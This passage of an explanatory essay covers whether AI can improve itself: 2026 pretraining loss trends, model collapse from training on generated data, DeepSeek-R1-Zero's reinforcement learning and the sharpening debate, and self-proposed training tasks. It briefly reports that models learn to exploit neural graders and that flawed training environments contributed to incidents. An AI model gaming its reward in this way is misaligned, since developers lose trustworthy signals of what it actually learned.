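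The test also covers only code, all of it from one company. A developer could lower this loss by adding more code to the training mix, without making the model better at predicting history books. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the share of code as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve base models.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Better data is one possible explanation. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than recipes at small scale, and OpenAI may have found a better way to filter or synthesize text. But OpenAI has not published what these models trained on, so this is a guess.

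AI may also have sped up the research. Patel and Han pass on the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training small models on different text and keeping whatever works. There is evidence of a speed-up elsewhere. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Pachocki seems to expect the largest effect in the future, writing that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

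The third explanation requires no new cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept having ideas and its computing power kept growing. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it had overcome the scaling problem, OpenAI could apply the saved-up ideas and then train on the unused computing power in a few quick steps. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for one of the largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months.

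gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

It's probably the best of the three explanations for why the break is so sharp. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart supports it, since he sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. He also notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. Part of the progress in 2026 therefore seems to have been a return to a level that OpenAI had already reached by making a model very large.

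The explanations can also all be partly true. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate them. If the loss had fallen no faster per unit of computing power than before, bigger training runs would explain the break. If it had fallen faster, better data or methods would have to explain the difference, and it would still be unclear whether people or AI systems had come up with them.

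### Anthropic's curve and the missing jump in capability

A second company's figures make gw's account more plausible. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this difference is partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test text, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but can't directly compare their values.

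If useful text had been running out in 2024 and 2025, it should have affected both companies, so the flat stretch looks more like a problem at OpenAI.

Kaplan calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool", because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

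So the loss reflects only part of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's models improved greatly in 2024 and 2025 while the loss barely moved, and broad measures of capability show no jump in 2026 to match the sharp fall in loss that year. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning.

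OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning in general raised capabilities a great deal but hardly changed the loss.

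Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on 5 December. The loss measures how well a base model predicts each token immediately. Most capability tests let the finished model write thousands of tokens first, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Models differ in how well they use those tokens, and a model can get better at using them while its immediate predictions stay the same. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's progress has come from both better immediate predictions and better use of those tokens, in different proportions at different times.

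This explanation fits the years before 2026 well but is less satisfying for 2026. For the capability index to stay steady that year, gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That may have happened, perhaps because OpenAI changed its priorities. Developers may also need time to turn a better base model into higher test scores. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

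### Data from beyond the public web

Training data can also come from outside the public web. Companies, hospitals and personal email accounts hold enormous amounts of private data, but privacy law and the owners' interests keep most of it out of reach. AI companies can train models on how people use their products, such as which of a model's suggested code changes a user keeps. Video is another large source. *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training.

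Developers also buy environments for reinforcement learning, such as a working copy of an online shop where a model can practise placing orders and a program checks whether the right order went through. Practice in these environments is closer to what Silver and Sutton mean by experience. The supply of this kind of training data depends on how many environments people or models can build rather than on how much people have written.

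Access to the web has become more restricted. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used dataset. Within about a year, website owners had asked AI crawlers not to collect at least 28% of the text from the dataset's most important and actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these requests, and earlier copies still exist, but developers who respect them have less text to use. Marin uses only datasets whose licences are broadly permissive or explicitly allow training. One of its sources, a collection of code, shrinks slightly as programmers ask for their work to be removed.

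### Whether data has been a ceiling

A shortage of data has not stopped pretraining from improving so far. Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic was still falling in late 2026, and it seems to have been falling faster than before at both companies.

How much room is left is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many tokens developers use for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes roughly six operations per token per parameter. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, that comes to about 18 trillion tokens, well within the stock of 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text, because it costs less to run afterwards. Patel and Han say that leading models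 go up to 100 times beyond the rule. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same 10²⁶ operations would take about 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the estimated stock.

A company in that position must already be repeating text, using sources beyond the public web, or training on a lot of synthetic data. Patel and Han write that the leading labs obviously use synthetic data widely, but none of the published curves show how much of the progress depends on it. Step 1 holds either way, because it only requires that developers can find or make enough data. But the more data they make, the more the argument depends on step 2, since models trained carelessly on other models' output can lose variety and accuracy, a problem called model collapse.

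## Training a model on its own output: collapse and how it is avoided

AlphaZero trained on its own games without getting worse, but the rules determined the result of every game. Most text has no comparable check, so step 2 is most doubtful when a language model learns from its own writing without any outside check.

### The decline over nine generations

The best-known evidence of collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024). The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this dataset, had that model write another,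 and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 34 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

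The writing also became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To rule out repetitive text as the cause, the researchers also ran a version that penalised repeats, but those models did even worse, with double the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. Models first lose rare content, and later their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. They trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical, because a finite sample misses rare things. If no text generated by one model mentions an obscure battle, the next model can't learn about it from that text. A model may also be unable to represent the data, just as a single bell curve can't fit data with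 two peaks. Finally, training may find a worse fit than the model could represent.

### Why copying narrows a distribution

The statistical error appears even in the simplest possible model. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². Draw *n* numbers from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this variance is slightly too small on average. If each new curve supplies the numbers for the next, the expected variance after *k* rounds is

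E[σ²ₖ] = ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵏ · σ²

With *n* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With *n* = 10,000, about 99% remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias, but the curve still collapses. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one even with this correction. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but the product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance.

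*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) derives the same factor for a distribution over separate items, such as words. If each generation learns only the frequencies in *n* samples from the previous one, the chance that two random draws differ is multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n* each generation, on average.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing the original

In these examples, each generation throws away the data that came before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the pile. The loss rose over the generations when they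 replaced the data. When they added to it, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here only means the data that came first.)

A larger dataset alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also trained models on datasets that grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic data, and those models still got worse, though more slowly.

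The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, where the model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's generated data replaces the previous data, every round adds as much noise as the first, so the error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of the first model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an older statistical result for the second round, which shows that an estimate from data generated by a fitted model has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data.

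If the data accumulates, the batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's, using the formulas of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

| Training data in each round | Round 10 | Round 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
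| Only the newest batch, always the same size | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Only the newest model's output, but more of it each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows without limit, slowly |
| The original data and every batch since | 1.55 | 1.63 | Stays below 1.65 |

The last row is encouraging about collapse, but it doesn't show improvement. The hundredth model is still 63% worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise cites research in which accumulating too much synthetic data led to a worse final model than training on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulating data only partly prevented collapse in a model that generates images of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

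### How much harm a small share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are more pessimistic. They claim that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also use linear regression, and for large datasets their formula is approximately

error ≈ σ² · *d*/*n* + *p*² · *c*²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, *d* the number of quantities to estimate, *n* the number of examples, *p* the synthetic share, and *c*² how far the synthetic data departs from the truth. More data shrinks only the first term. If *p* stays fixed, the error stops falling at *p*²*c*², however much data the developer adds.

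Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two groups define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over many rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that stops falling as the dataset grows, which can happen in a single round.

The floor shrinks quickly as the synthetic share falls. If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, the floor is 0.25 when half the dataset is synthetic, but 0.0001 when 1% is. The ordinary error only gets that low with 10,000 examples per estimated quantity. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result for a share of 0.1%, where the floor would be one millionth. "Collapse" in this sense can therefore be too small to notice, although language models are not linear regressions, so these numbers don't carry over to them directly.

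Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, human-written forum posts are synthetic data for a model tested on a physics exam. The formula therefore describes training on the wrong distribution in general, of which training on model-written text is one example.

They did test language models, training them on real stories mixed with stories generated by GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected an eventual plateau but didn't train long enough to show one for these mixtures. In a separate test using only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones at first, but worse after about 30 billion tokens.

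More recent work mostly agrees that the danger lies in replacing all real data with synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in its model under full replacement, but adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two remedies from earlier studies: keeping all past data or adding fresh real data in every round. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, but notes that models handling several kinds of data are less affected when they use more computing power for each output.

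Developers can easily meet the main condition because they can keep the web crawls made before chatbots became common. New human text is harder to get. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to track model-written text across the web, which gives companies that collected their data early an advantage.

### The gap between generating and judging

In the cases described so far, each model learned from whatever its predecessor wrote. Developers can instead train only on the good outputs. This changes the result if a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, which is plausible for many problems. For example, finding a number that satisfies *x*³ + *x* = 30 takes some searching, but substituting 3 quickly confirms that it works.

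The gap between generating and judging is the average quality of the answers a model selects minus the average quality of all its answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 320 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so 64% of the selected answers are correct, compared with 40% of the original answers. The gap is 24 percentage points, and training on the selected answers can give the next model some of that improvement. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and filtering would not help.

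Filtering reduces variety, though. In the bell curve example, if higher numbers are better and the judge is perfect, keeping the top half raises the mean by 0.8 standard deviations but leaves only 36% of the variance. One round of filtering narrows the distribution about as much as 100 rounds of unfiltered copying with *n* = 100. A developer who filters heavily still needs the original data or some other source of variety.

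Models can usefully judge text that people wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of the FineWeb-Edu dataset had a Llama 3 model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings to select pages. Training on the selected pages improved scores by 12% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 24% on ARC, a set of science questions.

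The evidence is worse when models judge their own reasoning. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models could not correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried. The paper also cites Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and reports that the gains level off after a few rounds. These experiments don't measure the gap directly, because a model might recognise an error without being able to fix it. But they suggest that the gap can shrink to zero or become negative when a model checks its reasoning using only more of the same reasoning.

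Using a different model as the judge may help less than it seems, because a judge that shares the writer's mistakes will tend to approve them. Zenil had 26 versions of language models from five families predict digits in simple sequences, and compared how their predictions departed from any mixture of the rules behind those sequences. The departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. Zenil calls the comparison exploratory, and part of the correlation may come from how he fitted the data.

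### Zenil's case against closed loops

Zenil uses these ideas to argue against the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. He says that training a model on its own output is not an "improvement operator", meaning a step that makes a system better. Next-token prediction trains a model to match the distribution of its training text. If the model wrote that text and the sample is unlimited, it already matches the distribution perfectly and has nothing to learn. If the sample is finite, the model's output loses variety.

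An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that a model must degenerate if the share of real data in each round tends to zero. The revised version drops this claim, and a simple calculation shows why. In an idealised model that fits its training mixture exactly, a round with a real share α multiplies the model's distance from the true distribution by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they tend to zero, but after 99 rounds a hundredth of the original distance remains. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half its original value. The outcome therefore depends on the total correction across all rounds, not just the share in the latest one.

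Zenil also exempts systems whose output is checked against something external. A program that plays a game by fixed rules can improve even if all its games are synthetic. A model can also improve if it submits proofs to a sound proof checker, times its code on a trusted benchmark, or runs an experiment and records the measurement. Zenil doesn't count any of these systems as closed, so AlphaZero is not a counterexample.

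He illustrates the difference with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program receives eight digits and searches for the rule. In the closed version, it adds its own prediction to the evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the other versions, it receives one true digit per round, either at a random position or at the position where its candidate rules differ most.

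| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true digit where it is most uncertain | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions fitted their accepted evidence perfectly throughout, so a program in the closed loop could not have detected its failure from the fit. The comparison is uneven, however, because the successful versions received correct answers, which are new data, whereas a verifier in most fields only accepts or rejects a model's output.

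The theorem is sound, but it assumes that each generation trains only on samples from the last one, without older data, filtering or outside feedback. Leading developers instead keep human text, select what they train on, and use verifiers for code and mathematics. Zenil acknowledges that the equations don't simulate the training of a leading model. His argument is stronger in fields without a verifier, where the judge is often another model that learned from similar text. In those fields, training may still be close to a closed loop even if the pipeline has many separate parts.

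### Self-generated text that improved pretraining

The Stanford thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, from March 2026, reports that a model improved its basic abilities without a verifier. Starting from a fixed amount of human text, the model generated extra text for its own pretraining. It did not learn from an existing instruction-tuned model, so the gain did not simply come from a stronger model's knowledge. The comparison also held computing power equal.

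This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem Zenil relies on, which implies that processing a dataset can't add information about whatever produced it. A model with limited computing power never extracts everything its data contains. In one of Zenil's own experiments, a small neural network trained on the first 16 digits of a sequence predicted later digits with 54% accuracy. A program that averaged the predictions of every candidate rule consistent with the same 16 digits reached 75%. The program had no additional observations of the sequence, but it did have a set of possible rules to search, which the network lacked.

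Self-generated text may help in a similar way. Two documents can together imply a fact that neither states, and the fact becomes easier to learn once a model writes it out. If this explains the thesis's result, the gains are limited, because the model can only write out what its human text already implies. The limit is very high in mathematics, where a few axioms imply a huge number of theorems. It is much lower for questions about the physical world that nobody has investigated, because rewriting text can't supply the missing observations.

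## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning with a verifier might take a language model further than rewriting its training text, because the verifier adds outside information by rejecting wrong answers. The best-known test of this is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek gave a base model hard problems and checked its answers, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model improved greatly. Researchers still disagree about whether it gained new abilities or just got better at using those it had, and the answer matters for step 3 of the argument.

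### How DeepSeek trained the model

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, describes the method. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The training then repeated four operations:

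1. The model receives a question and writes 16 answers, each with some reasoning followed by a final result.
2. Fixed rules check whether each answer is correct and whether the model has put its reasoning and its result in the right places.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It makes the answers that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely.

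The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's *advantage*, where *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Here *G* is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the model writes four answers, all correctly formatted, and only one is right. Counting only the correctness mark, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right.

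If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. AlphaZero used a search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such search and could only reinforce reasoning it had already produced by chance. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If its chance is one in a million, it will almost certainly learn nothing from that problem directly.

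DeepSeek limited how much each update could change the model and penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 updates, so the model could still move a long way from where it started. The run had 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The total was about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

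DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training. Fixed rules can have loopholes too. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

### Higher scores and longer answers

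DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common result, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors. They are no longer impressive for an AI system, but they showed that a model could make this much progress without worked solutions in its reinforcement learning. (The text it saw in pretraining surely included plenty of them.)

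The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. They lengthened as the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, accuracy and length both jumped. The model also suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as evidence that the model was developing its own strategies.

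It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of conversational examples and used models trained on preferences to score answers to tasks without exact solutions. So reinforcement learning alone had given R1-Zero strong but rather narrow skills.

### The case that training only sharpens

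Three months later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. The paper compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem.

Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For one problem, if each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success,

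pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on one problem and no chance on the other. The trained model solves far more on average with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
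| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the reinforcement-trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model did better with one attempt, but its base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

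The probabilities a model gives to its possible answers add up to one, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely. If a method works on most training problems, the model may start using it everywhere, including on the few problems that need a different method. Yue and colleagues tested whether this loss of variety explained the result by making a trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little at high *k*, but the base model still solved more problems.

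In a check of only two problems, they also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as the answers it was most likely to write itself. They found long answers with self-correction among the base model's own attempts at the hardest AIME questions, which weakens DeepSeek's reading of the "aha moment". The base model may have learned to self-correct from human text, and reinforcement learning may have made self-correction common.

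Distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. A small model can therefore learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one. We can't tell from this where DeepSeek-R1 got them, since it had both a much larger base model and a lot of reinforcement learning.

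### Lucky guesses and short training runs

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, which becomes a serious problem for pass@k when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from that range would have a 64% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably account for only part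 of the base models' lead in mathematics.

The short training is a bigger weakness. One of the programming models was trained for 832 updates, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models were also much smaller than DeepSeek's. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether models trained for longer would eventually beat the base model.

In May 2025, an Nvidia project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 updates on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt the researchers ran. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it was not a pure base model, but the result is still evidence that reinforcement learning can widen what a model can do.

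A model gets no useful score from a problem it never solves, but it can still learn to solve that problem by learning the parts separately. Suppose a problem needs two ideas, and a base model has a 1% chance of finding each. It has one chance in 10,000 of finding both, so its pass@256 is only about 2.5%. It succeeds more often on easier problems that need just one of the ideas, and it can learn from those successes. If training on the easier problems raises both chances to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts, although it may never have solved it during training.

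This suggests that much of the outcome depends on the choice of training problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with experiments on small models and artificial tasks, in which the researchers controlled all the training data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum is a planned progression of problems, which is a natural way to keep them at the right difficulty.

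By 2026 the results no longer look contradictory. Short training on a fixed set of problems tends to make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on well-chosen problems can give it new abilities. But the public experiments that show this used fairly small models, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat them on the largest ones.

### Reliability as an ability

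Even pure sharpening can let a model finish tasks that it could not finish before. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it in about two attempts out of three.

Under pass@k, the weaker model "can" do the task if *k* is large enough. But Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct solution. They chose values of *k* up to 1,024 because that many attempts is practical for developers. The boundary of what a base model can do therefore depends partly on how many attempts are practical, and for long tasks that number is small.

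Many attempts are also useless if nobody can tell which one succeeded. A mathematician with a proof checker can generate a thousand attempts and keep the one that works, but a patient who gets 256 diagnoses, one of them correct, is not much better off than before. In fields without a verifier, people mostly use "ability" to mean being reliably right on the first attempt.

Reliability alone would not satisfy step 3, however, because a system can be reliable at things that people already know how to do.

 

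### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence on large models is that GPT-4o and o3 differ in capability despite their similar pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the values, including those for GPT-4.5 and the earlier reasoning model o1.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
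|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly by making the model larger. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with hardly any change in loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

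Anthropic competes with OpenAI and was arguing against relying on pretraining loss alone, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives that model a score of 128 on Epoch's public index, where o1 scores about 143 and o3 about 147. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

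Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference. o3 also writes far more before it answers, and its developers had another year to improve the rest of its training. But the effects of reinforcement learning and longer writing are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra writing well. When OpenAI released o3, it reported using ten times as much computing power as before for this training, and ten times as much for reasoning, and that performance was still improving.

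Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer models still scored higher, and their scores rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that roughly half of the frontier's progress came from something other than better text prediction, which includes distillation and longer reasoning as well as reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

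None of these comparisons settles the dispute over sharpening, because the indexes don't measure what a base model could do with hundreds of attempts. Perhaps GPT-4o's base model could have solved most of the problems that o3 solves if it had a few hundred tries at each. Only OpenAI can test this, because it has not released the base model.

### What this means for step 3

Reinforcement learning with a verifier clearly makes language models much better at checkable tasks, and it can do so without human-written solutions to those tasks. It can clearly also narrow the range of problems a model solves. It now seems that it can sometimes give a model new abilities, but it is unknown how much these contribute to what the leading models can do.

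This uncertainty has limited importance for step 3, because pass@k comparisons show whether a model has gone beyond its base model, while step 3 requires it to go beyond what it learned from human data. A trained model could surpass its base model without producing anything new to humanity. Sharpening alone could also produce something new. If a base model writes a valid proof of an open conjecture once in 100,000 attempts, a proof checker can identify it, even though no human has written that proof before. Training on the proof would make the model more likely to produce similar ideas, which would let it find some harder proofs.

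This process needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its roughly 200,000 questions only 1.6 times. But a model learns less from any fixed set as it improves, because every attempt at a question it always answers correctly gets the same score. Someone then has to write harder questions, unless the model can write them itself.

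## Models that write their own training tasks

A model that writes its own problems could keep them just hard enough to learn from, much as AlphaZero always faced an opponent at its own level. Self-training would then need no human questions or answers. Several research groups have built such systems since 2025. These systems test steps 1 to 3 together, because the model has to make useful data, learn from it without degrading, and surpass what human data taught it.

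### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model write programming puzzles and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked both. Each puzzle hides one part of a set of three: a program, an input and an output. Take a program that adds up the positive numbers in a list:

| Type of puzzle | What the solver sees | What it has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
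| Deduction | The program and an input | The output | For [3, −1, 4], the answer is 7 |
| Abduction | The program and an output | An input that produces it | For 7, both [7] and [3, −1, 4] are right |
| Induction | A short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs | The program | [3, −1, 4] gives 7 and [−2, 5] gives 5, and the program must also work on hidden pairs |

The training loop works like this:

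1. As proposer, the model looks at a few earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the same model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks each answer.
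4. The proposer receives a reward that depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeeded.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

The proposer's reward is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise

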